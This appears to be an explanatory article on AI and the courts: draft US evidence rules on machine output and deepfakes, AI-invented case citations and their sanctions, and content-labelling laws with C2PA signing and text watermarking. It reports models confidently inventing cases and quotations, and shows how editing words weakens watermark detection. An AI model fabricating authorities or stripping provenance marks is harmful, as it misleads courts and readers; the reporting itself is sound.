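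The redraft still has a problem with scope. It uses a 2020 statute's definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. The Justice Department noted that much courtroom technology combines AI with other software. A lawyer offering a breath-testing machine's output would have to find out whether the machine's latest update included a trained model. The redraft exempts facts of which a court can take judicial notice, such as distances on Google Maps, but the department doubted that judges would agree on which technologies qualify.

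Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI instead of applying the reliability test in Rule 702. A witness could then report a chatbot's conclusion only if an exception applied. The committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is to bring the absent speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. That objection is incomplete, because courts already admit many statements by absent people, such as routine business records, when the circumstances make them trustworthy. But a hearsay rule would also need a definition of an AI statement, which would raise the same dispute over scope.

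### A two-step test for alleged deepfakes

Rule 901, the current rule on authenticity, requires the party offering a recording to present only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Anyone who recognises the voice or the scene can usually supply that evidence. The jury then decides whether the recording is genuine.

Draft Rule 901(c) would make evidence harder to admit when there is a real reason to doubt its authenticity. Suppose a landlord sues a tenant and offers a voicemail in which the tenant seems to threaten to burn the building down. The tenant says that AI made it. Today the landlord can testify that he knows the tenant's voice, and the jury will probably hear the recording. Under the draft, the dispute would go through two steps.

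The tenant would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the message, in whole or in part. Merely claiming that the message was a deepfake would not be enough, and the ordinary rule would apply. But the tenant might have phone company records showing no call to the landlord that week and a receipt showing that the landlord had paid for a voice-cloning service.

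The landlord would then have to prove to the judge that the voicemail is more likely than not authentic. Recognizing the voice would ordinarily not be enough, because a good fake can fool someone who knows the speaker. A copy from the phone company's server, with a matching time, might be enough. If the judge thought the chances were exactly even, the jury would not hear the message. If the judge admitted it, the tenant could still argue to the jury that it was fake.

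The draft would have changed the result in some cases. The committee's minutes describe a federal case in Virginia in which a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. The draft would help the challenger in that case. In New York, an appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake, and a dissenting judge complained that the majority was making every party prove its recordings are real. There, the draft would help the party offering the video.

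### What could a challenger prove?

The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, asked how anyone could get past the first step if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that the evidence need not come from the picture or sound. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an eight-item list that Capra proposed in September, which includes missing or odd metadata (the details a device stores with a file, such as the time and place), inconsistent timestamps, the absence of the original file, gaps in the record of who held it, and the other side's known use of generative AI. By Brinsa's count, someone could find at most two of the eight items by watching or listening.

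Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, worried that the first step might be too easy, because a defendant might only have to swear that he is not the person in the video. If a sworn denial is enough, prosecutors may have to hire an expert whenever a defendant is willing to sign one. If it isn't, an innocent person shown in a fake may have nothing else to offer, because the evidence of the forgery is on the forger's computer. The threat of a perjury charge would discourage some false denials, though probably not from a defendant facing life in prison. The draft lets trial judges decide how much weight to give a denial.

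The stricter test would cover only generative AI, so it isn't clear that it would apply when a challenger can prove that a video is false but doesn't know whether AI or ordinary editing software made it. Furman suggested covering all fakes, which would also remove the need to define generative AI. Capra was reluctant because a wider rule would unsettle established law on matters such as social media posts. But the danger to the jury is the same whatever made the fake, so the wider rule seems better, at least for audio and video.

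### Technology companies on detection

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. She said that each company marks its images in its own way, so there is no universal check, and that the marking systems will improve but will not become completely reliable. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said people cannot tell recent AI media from authentic material. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) treated Anderson's remarks as a warning to the courts.

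Both companies sell or give away the tools that make such media, but they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it is to detect. Anderson and Norder also work on the labels their companies attach to AI content. Their evidence weakens one argument for Rule 901(c), that judges would get better at spotting fakes with practice. Practice may still help judges assess logs, original files and witnesses' accounts of where a recording came from.

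This favours parties that keep good records. A bank can produce its camera system's access log and the original file, while a tenant who received a genuine video through a messaging app, which typically strips out metadata, has much less evidence of its authenticity. Under the draft, however, the tenant would have to meet the higher standard of authenticity only after the other side had produced some evidence of fabrication.

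### Fifteen judges out of 931

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges. Of the 931 who replied, 15 (1.6 per cent) said a party had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake, and most of those had seen it happen once. Among the judges who had never faced such a challenge, 82 per cent would want some initial evidence before considering one, and a narrow majority favoured amending the rules.

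The survey covers only challenges that judges noticed, so it does not measure how many fakes went unchallenged. One judge reported a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. Brinsa found no sign in the public record that a forensic examination had detected the fake, and nobody has established that AI made it. The survey also leaves out state courts, which hear most family disputes, where a parent could easily fake an abusive message.

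Several committee members took the low number as a reason to wait, since courts have long dealt with forged documents and offering a fake is already a crime. But prosecution depends on somebody discovering the fake. Riana Pfefferkorn argued in a 2020 article that courts already have sufficient tools, and still holds that view, according to a talk summary from Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article in the *University of Chicago Legal Forum*, proposes that judges weigh a disputed item's value against the danger of unfair prejudice under Rule 403 before letting a jury decide whether it is genuine. Judges could do this immediately, but Rule 403 favours admission, and a faked confession would look extremely valuable if the judge assumed it might be real.

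### The liar's dividend

As people learn that fakes are easy to make, a guilty person can more plausibly call a real recording fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. In 2023, in a California lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recorded remarks by Elon Musk about the car's driver-assistance system were genuine, arguing that deepfakes often target famous people. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to testify about whether he made the remarks.

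The first step of Rule 901(c) would prevent a party from obtaining a hearing with a bare accusation, but a lawyer could still hint to jurors that nothing on a screen can be trusted. The committee thinks judges can already deal with such hints. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easily text messages can be faked, because he had not connected the demonstration to his own case. Another federal judge set aside a defence verdict after the defendant's lawyer told jurors, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

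Shapiro thought a special rule might encourage deepfake claims, because lawyers could invoke it and delay trials. This is possible, though a notice requirement would move most of those arguments to before the trial. She also predicted that judges would rarely enforce that requirement against criminal defendants, who are reluctant to reveal their strategy. If she is right, prosecutors would still face the surprise claims the rule is meant to prevent.

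### Towards the shelf

UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that in 2025 the committee chose to keep a finished text of Rule 901(c) ready, without adopting it straight away, so that it could act quickly if problems arose. Furman noted in May, however, that even a draft published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. The committee then postponed both AI rules to its autumn meeting, which he expected to add another year.

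LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, describes the purpose of the October symposium as deciding whether either rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on lawyers and how to define AI. Shelving Rule 901(c) would do little harm while challenges remain rare, since its text is nearly ready. Rule 707 is harder to shelve because federal defenders say they already face the evidence it covers.

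### Rules in New York, Louisiana and Ontario

State judges have already begun to rule on AI-generated evidence. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, a damages expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his calculations. He could not remember what he had asked it or explain how it worked. The judge typed the same investment question into Copilot on three court computers and got three different answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. They differed by only about 0.3 per cent, but a calculator would have given the same figure each time. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing on whether to admit it.

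Ontario is preparing rules for both problems that Grossman and Grimm describe. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the draft covers AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and that the committee responsible expected to have the text in November 2026.

Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers in civil cases to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who offers an item without disclosing that it is false or artificially manipulated, when they knew or should have known, can face punishment for contempt of court and professional discipline. The duty applies however the item was falsified, so nobody has to define AI. It also requires the lawyer to check the file before the opponent sees it. In the landlord's case, his lawyer would have to ask for the original voicemail rather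 than rely on an emailed copy.

A duty on lawyers doesn't cover people who represent themselves, who may be the most likely to submit fake evidence. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted video testimony from a supposed witness whose face was blurred and barely moved. In September 2025 the judge concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case, using the court's ordinary power to punish misconduct.

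## Invented citations in court filings

The California judge who dismissed *Mendones* had to decide whether a video was a deepfake. Checking a legal citation is easier, because anyone can look up a case and see whether it exists. People still file false citations, and since 2023 more than two thousand court decisions have dealt with material that AI apparently made up.

### How a model invents a case

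American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. The citation 925 F.3d 1339, for example, refers to page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and its training text contained a great many such citations, so it can produce one with believable parties, a court and a year even if no such case exists. The model does not look anything up unless its developer has connected it to a search tool.

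Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites research that blames the way developers train and test models for the fact that they rarely leave a gap instead. If a test gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one, a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 marks on average, and "I don't know" earns none. Suppose the test also took off k marks for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right would then earn, on average,

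p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If a wrong citation cost ten times as much as a right one was worth, the model should answer only when its chance of being right was above about 91 per cent.

Demir tested this by giving models excerpts from court opinions and asking them to pick the holding (the legal point) for which the court had cited a case. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar wrong one and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six general-purpose models picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 per cent of those questions. Demir also tested four specialised models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these picked a wrong holding in 30 per cent of the same questions, but it also chose "none" in 26 per cent of the questions that included the right holding.

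Newer models do not always produce fewer false citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 per cent of GPT-3.5's citations were false, because the case didn't exist or the name and number belonged to different cases. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one false citation at the lower rate and a 74 per cent chance at the higher one.

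Research services built for lawyers also gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of questions in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research an answer, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. Judge Kevin Castel couldn't either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On 25 April Mata's lawyers filed what they said were excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written.

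One of the invented cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a decision of the federal appeals court in Atlanta, whose clerk confirmed that the court had never made such a ruling. In the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and found that its citation led to an unrelated case. Schwartz had searched for the full decision without finding it, but said he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case.

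Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and said the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem early. He attached the *Varghese* text to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library reports that when Westlaw and its main rival, Lexis, added the ruling to their collections, they at first included the fake case too.

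### Bans, certificates and Rule 11

Some judges responded by banning AI drafting. Judge Sharon Coleman of the federal court in Chicago forbids parties to use AI to draft memoranda. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) points out that a lawyer could still do the research with a chatbot and write up a fake case by hand. Proving a breach also requires proving that AI wrote the text.

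Many more judges require lawyers to disclose AI use or certify their filings. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas told lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that they had checked the AI text against traditional databases. At least 300 judges have since issued similar orders, according to National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025). Martinson (2025), in *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*, describes a stricter order from Pennsylvania, where Magistrate Judge José Arteaga requires filers to identify the AI-written portions, name the tools and certify every citation. The federal district courts in Nebraska and Hawaii each have one disclosure rule that applies to the whole court.

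Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already covers false citations. Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. A court can enforce the rule without knowing where a false citation came from.

In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, the Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer who had cited two nonexistent cases and attributed a false statement of law to a real one. He had not directly acknowledged using AI. Chief Judge Erin Lagesen thought he probably had, but based the fine on his signature, which certifies much the same thing under Oregon's rules, rather than on any use of AI. Lagesen (2025) also objected to calling such errors "hallucinations", since AI produces nonexistent law "in accordance with its design".

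A duty to check citations won't catch a binding decision that the AI missed. Williams (2026) notes in *From Process to Evidence* that nothing in a machine-written brief points to such an omission, so the lawyer would have to redo the research to find it. Opposing lawyers may do that research anyway, because a missing decision could win them the case.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has been compiling *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court cases involving material invented by AI, since 2025. It includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, but not if the other side merely accused them of it. It also includes a few decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The list covers dozens of countries and includes warnings as well as fines.

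Charlotin's list of hallucinations in legal filings had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." American federal courts alone receive roughly 300,000 new civil cases a year, which supports his view, but the list leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that judges ignored.

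People representing themselves file most of the court documents that contain invented citations. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 American cases on 12 October, of which 885 involved self-represented people and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Ninety per cent of the firms involved had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. Small firms are very common, so this doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless, but they have fewer colleagues to check a brief. Large firms have also made this mistake. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in 2026 for a filing full of AI errors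 (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

### Why the count fell

Part of the fall may be due to a delay in recording cases. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October and 150 more by 23 November, but only 117 of its decisions dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were older decisions. More older decisions will probably be added, and the gap between the second and third quarters is only 59 cases.

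Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement, but the newest model they tested dates from late 2025, so their results don't rule out progress since then. AI use also seems to have kept growing. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1 per cent as AI-written in 2023 and about 18 per cent in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, but if AI drafting grew while invented citations fell, the number caught per AI-drafted filing must have dropped sharply.

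Sanctions are a less convincing explanation. Judges were already fining lawyers in 2024 and 2025, while cases were multiplying. Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers and may never have heard of *Mata*. Fear of embarrassment may have led some firms to check citations more carefully, but by October 2026 there had already been more lawyers' cases that year than in all of 2025.

The third possibility is that the errors have become harder to notice. Robert links to a *Texas Lawyer* report of 16 November under a headline stating that fake citations are falling and subtler errors may be taking their place. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, similarly observed that in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the problem now often takes the form of false quotations from real cases. The brief before her had 16 invented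 quotations and five serious misstatements. Demir found that 933 of 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database, about 42 per cent, involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support.

That 42 per cent covers all years together, so it can't show that subtle errors are replacing crude ones. But subtle errors are easier to miss. A clerk can find out in a minute that *Varghese* doesn't exist, whereas checking a paraphrase means reading the decision. Software helps only partly. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had a GPT-5 agent with access to legal databases look for them. It found 84 per cent of the errors but only 53 per cent of the wrong page references. Judging by its combined score for accuracy and completeness, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

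Better models probably explain much of the fall in reported invented citations, and undetected errors probably explain some of the rest. Researchers could test this by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each quarter, instead of counting only those that judges write about.

In a Delaware case, a subtle error survived a correction. Richard Rollo, who chaired the AI subcommittee at his law firm, filed a brief with invented quotations. After the other side complained, he filed a corrected version without the quotation marks, but it still described the cases wrongly, as Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. The judge fined him $2,500. She did not fine the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

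### From a warning to $110,204

Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the American lawyers' cases, and the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, mostly the other side's legal fees, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. The judge also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, partly because the evidence suggested that the client had taken part, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

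Some penalties affect a lawyer's right to practise. The Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months in June 2026. A judge in Massachusetts refused to let a Florida lawyer appear in a case because of fake citations in Wyoming the year before. Judges have repeatedly said that lawyers would have received lighter penalties if they had promptly admitted the mistake. Elrod's court fined Heather Hersh $2,500 after she first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted to using AI only when the judges asked her directly.

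Oregon's Court of Appeals fines lawyers $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation or misstatement of the law. The lawyer in *Ringo* paid $2,000 under these rates. William Ghiorso, whose brief cited 15 invented cases, would have owed $16,500, but the court fined him $10,000 after noting his serious health problems, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*.

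Oregon's charge of $500 per false citation is predictable and rises with the number of false citations, but it may be too low to make checking worthwhile for a lawyer who thinks only about the fine. Suppose checking a citation takes ten minutes, worth $50, and 6.57 per cent of a model's citations are false, the rate for GPT-5.1. Even if the court caught every false citation, the average fine per unchecked citation would be about $33. At GPT-3.5's rate of 25 per cent, it would be $125. The fine therefore gives lawyers less reason to check as models improve, unless it is raised. In practice, the publicity, having to pay the other side's fees and the risk of losing the brief probably matter more to a lawyer than the fine.

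Those other consequences matter less to someone without a licence to lose. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges have not imposed big fines on non-lawyers. That seems fair, since many of them can't afford a lawyer or a Westlaw subscription. A court can still refuse to consider the filing. In June 2026 Oregon's Supreme Court dismissed a petition because of false AI-generated citations, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

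### Did disclosure orders work?

Both *National Law Review* articles argue that disclosure orders failed, on the grounds that the number of fake citations kept rising even as judges issued hundreds of orders. This is weak evidence, since AI use was rising too. A proper test would compare error rates in courts with and without such orders, but Charlotin's list can't supply those rates because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each court receives.

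There are better reasons to doubt the orders. A lawyer who doesn't check citations is already breaking Rule 11 and can sign another certificate just as carelessly. The court usually discovers a missing disclosure only after someone has found the fake case, when it no longer needs the disclosure. A certificate could do more for people representing themselves, because it may be their first warning that a chatbot can invent a case. It would also make it harder for a lawyer to plead ignorance afterwards.

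The Fifth Circuit considered and dropped a circuit-wide rule that would have required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked the AI text for accuracy. The court received 13 comments, many of which said that existing rules already required accurate filings, and it posted a reminder on its website instead. Elrod wrote in 2026 that the problem was getting worse, but did not suggest reviving the proposal. The Illinois Supreme Court has advised judges not to require disclosure, though several judges there still require it.

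Newer rules mostly don't require filers to disclose AI use. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Under a model rule that New York judges may adopt, filers certify by signing that they have reviewed AI-assisted work for invented cases. Texas has proposed that signers vouch for their citations, quotations and holdings.

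### Links and attached cases

A more practical idea is to make filers show that each case exists. The 2025 *National Law Review* article proposes a rule requiring every citation to include a working hyperlink to an official website or a reputable database. A lawyer citing *Varghese* would find nothing to link to, and a clerk could check that each case exists by opening its link. New York's Commercial Division, a business court, has let judges require such links since 2020.

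The proposal exempts people representing themselves, who account for about 60 per cent of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Free sites such as CourtListener carry many decisions, so a court could ask self-represented people for links too and help those who struggle to provide them. Even with a link, the cited case may not support the argument.

The 2026 article instead proposes making lawyers attach a copy of every case they cite, and having the court's filing system reject any citation without one. It argues that nobody could produce the text of an invented case, but Mata's lawyers did when Castel ordered them to. An attachment rule would work only if the copies had to come from an official source. Attached copies would then have an advantage over links, because software could search them for the words the lawyer claims to quote.

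### Britain, and judges who use AI

British courts have the same problem on a smaller scale. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 British cases collected by October 2026, up from the two or three Lee knew of in February 2025. Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed cases, so the total isn't comparable with Charlotin's. People representing themselves account for 64 per cent of the cases and lawyers for 18 per cent, with the rest mixed or unclear. Nearly half come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal (which hears tax, benefits and immigration disputes, among others), where many people appear without a lawyer. The 13 newest include a divorce recognition case, a Scottish tax appeal and a claim against the theme park company Merlin.

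In Britain as in America, judges learn less and less from a disclosure alone. After striking out the brief in *Ringo*, the Oregon court let the lawyer file another if he certified that he had not drafted it with generative AI. But it allowed him to research with Westlaw and Lexis, which now include AI tools that have produced errors in other cases. As more research services and word processors add such tools, a lawyer who discloses every use will disclose AI use in nearly every filing. A clerk who checked only the filings with a disclosure would also miss the worst offenders, since people who admit to using AI are probably more careful than those who hide it.

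Disclosure after a mistake is more useful because it helps the court work out what else may be wrong. In its June decision, the Ninth Circuit told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court at once and say what caused it.

Judges use AI tools themselves. Williams cites a survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60 per cent said they used at least one AI tool and 30 per cent said they used AI for legal research. New York's court system considers general-purpose chatbots unsuitable for its judges' legal research and writing. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings with serious errors and later explained that their staff had used AI. Neither ruling had disclosed this, and lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors by reading the rulings.

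## Labels on AI-generated text, images and music

The European Union, China and California all have labelling laws for AI-generated content in force. These laws are meant for people who glance at a picture or play a song in the background and have no reason to check where it came from. By contrast, when a lawyer discloses AI use to a court, the judge and the opposing side will read the filing closely anyway.

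### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, which supply AI systems, from deployers, which use them for professional purposes. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Deployers must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

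People must be able to notice the deployer's label without special tools, so a hidden mark isn't enough. The label must appear by the time they first see the content, so a notice in a film's end credits comes too late.

The exemptions are wide. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers need not mark source code, very short strings of characters or the results of standard editing, such as spell-checking. Satire and fiction need only a discreet disclosure. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone is legally responsible for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written article without a label if an editor has properly checked it, but readers can't tell whether this happened.

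Private individuals are also exempt. A political party must label a realistic picture of a rival in handcuffs that its press office generates, but a supporter who makes the same picture at home and posts it has no duty under the Act. Only the generator's hidden mark would show where the supporter's picture came from.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which came into force six days earlier, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but hardly changed the labelling dates. The only labelling extension gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add the hidden marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

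A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic (European Commission, 2026). The published list of providers that signed doesn't include the image generator Midjourney, Elon Musk's xAI, or the song generators Suno and Udio. These companies still have to obey the law, but may have to answer more questions about how they comply.

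*EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the Act with the code, reports that signatories must put both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark on most content they distribute online, and must offer free detection tools. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) needs no mark. Companies may limit access to their text detectors to experts such as journalists and researchers, because those detectors are less reliable, so an ordinary reader may be unable to check an article for a watermark.

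### China's labels

China's labeling rules have applied since 1 September 2025. They require AI services to put hidden labels in the metadata of generated files, and also to add visible labels where the content could mislead people (AGORA's unofficial translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025).

Platforms have duties that Article 50 doesn't give them. They must check each file's metadata and add one of three notices:

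- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the notice must state this as a fact.
- If the metadata is missing but the person posting it declares AI use, the notice must warn that the content might be AI-generated.
- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI, the notice must describe the content as suspected AI.

Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. But a service may give a user a file without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps logs for at least six months. The logs help investigators who already have a suspicious file, but not people who see the file without a label.

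China's labelling measures set no fines of their own and leave penalties to other laws. In February 2026 the authorities announced that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items (TechNode, 2026). Li called this the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became mandatory (*China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, 2026). In April the regulators imposed penalties on three platforms, including warnings and orders to correct their practices (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026). In May Yicai Global (2026) reported that the regulator had taken down more than 520,000 short videos since January and told 12 large platforms to test and improve their labelling tools.

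By September a wider campaign against AI misuse had removed 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). It also targeted false information, vulgar content and impersonation, so the total is weak evidence about labels. None of these figures measures the share of AI content in China that carries a label. The campaigns also let the same officials decide what is unlabelled and what is false, and in China content judged false can include political criticism.

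### California's SB 942

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amendment delayed it from January. Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, giving the company's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier. They must also provide a free detection tool and let users add a visible label. The Act doesn't cover text, and it exempts services that offer only games, films or television that their users didn't make.

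A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company to keep the disclosure feature, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled it. From January 2027, large platforms will have to show users any provenance data they find in a file, and may not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer a way to sign genuine recordings.

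| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2026, or December for marks from older systems | September 2025 | August 2026 |
| Who adds hidden marks | Providers | AI services | Providers with over 1 million monthly users |
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who adds visible labels | Deployers, for deepfakes and some text | AI services, platforms and users | Users, if they choose to |
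| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Depends on other laws | $5,000 per violation per day |

One violation that lasted a year would cost a Californian company about $1.8 million, a small sum for the largest developers unless a court counts each unmarked image as a separate violation.

### Signed metadata

All three laws rely on technical ways to establish provenance. The most exact is signed metadata, and its main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the EU code's requirements for metadata.

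When a generator makes an image, it computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the image. It records how the image was made and signs the record and the hash with a private key that only the generator's company holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody edits the image with a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed entry to the file's history.

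Forging a signature without the key is practically impossible, which makes false accusations very rare. But the record's reliability still depends on whoever signed it. In 2025 Nikon had to revoke its cameras' certificates after a user found a flaw that let a camera sign a picture it hadn't taken.

The larger weakness is that the record is separate from the image itself. A screenshot doesn't copy the record, and many websites delete it when they process an upload. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether an image is AI-generated, since most genuine photographs don't have one either. As Mondaq explains, this is why the EU code also calls for watermarks within the content.

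### How a text watermark works

An image watermark changes pixels in ways that people can't see but software can detect. The best-known method for text comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) by Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland. A language model usually has several suitable next words to choose from. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to pick a random list of words from the vocabulary, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from that list. The list changes with every word, so readers don't notice it.

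Somebody with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the favoured words without having access to the model. If the favoured list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, an ordinary writer should use favoured words about a share γ of the time. For g favoured words out of T, the test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of favoured words above what chance would give, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance variation. Suppose a text has 200 words and γ is 0.25. Chance would give 50 favoured words, with a typical variation of about 6.1. If the text has 80, then

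z = (80 − 50) / 6.1 ≈ 4.9

Fewer than one unmarked text in 100,000 would score this high. If somebody replaces enough words that only 59 are favoured, the score falls to about 1.5, which roughly 8 per cent of unmarked texts would reach by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which would require 75 favoured words here, so the test would miss the edited text.

Length matters as much as editing. In a 50-word message with the same 40 per cent share of favoured words, z is only about 2.4, which is why the EU code exempts very short text. A long text can still be detected after some editing. If the edited version's share of favoured words held for 1,500 words, z would be about 4.0. The method also fails on text such as quotations and lists of dates, where favouring other words would introduce errors.

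Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, had no measurable effect on users' ratings in a 2024 trial on about 20 million Gemini responses. OpenAI also built one but didn't release it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that the company considered it 99.9 per cent effective on long enough passages, but that nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival's didn't. A law requiring every provider to watermark text removes that disadvantage, at least among companies that obey it.

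### Detectors

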